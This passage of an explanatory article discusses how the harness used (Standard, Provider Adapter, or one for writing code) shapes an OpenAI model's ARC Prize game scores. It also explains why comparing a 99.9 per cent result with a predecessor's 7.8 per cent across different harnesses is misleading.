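However, the Provider Adapter keeps the results of the model's own earlier work, and nothing in ARC Prize's description suggests that it contains information about the games, so it would be wrong to conclude that it supplied the missing skill. With the Standard harness, Astra is like a person who forgets everything between moves except what they have written down. That person might play badly because they are poor at working out rules or because they write poor notes. Astra's high scores with the Provider Adapter make the second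 explanation more likely. They are good evidence that Astra can work out the rules, at least in games of this kind, and the lower scores show that it does so less reliably when it has to depend on its notes.

Which figure is valid depends on the conclusion drawn from it, as Kane's account would suggest. ARC Prize prefers the Standard harness for comparing models from different companies, because it gives them all the same conditions. It also believes that a future system with general intelligence should be able to solve the games that way. The other figure is more useful to someone who wants to know what Astra can do with OpenAI's own tools. Comparing scores from different harnesses is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely repeated comparison, between 99.9 per cent for Astra and 7.8 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, used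 the Standard harness only for the older model. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with that harness, which is still a very large improvement.

ARC Prize also ran Astra with a third harness that let it write and run its own programs. Astra built maze solvers, planners and small software libraries for particular games. ARC Prize says readers should treat those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. The figures of 62.7 and 99.9 per cent are also combined results, although their harnesses do less.
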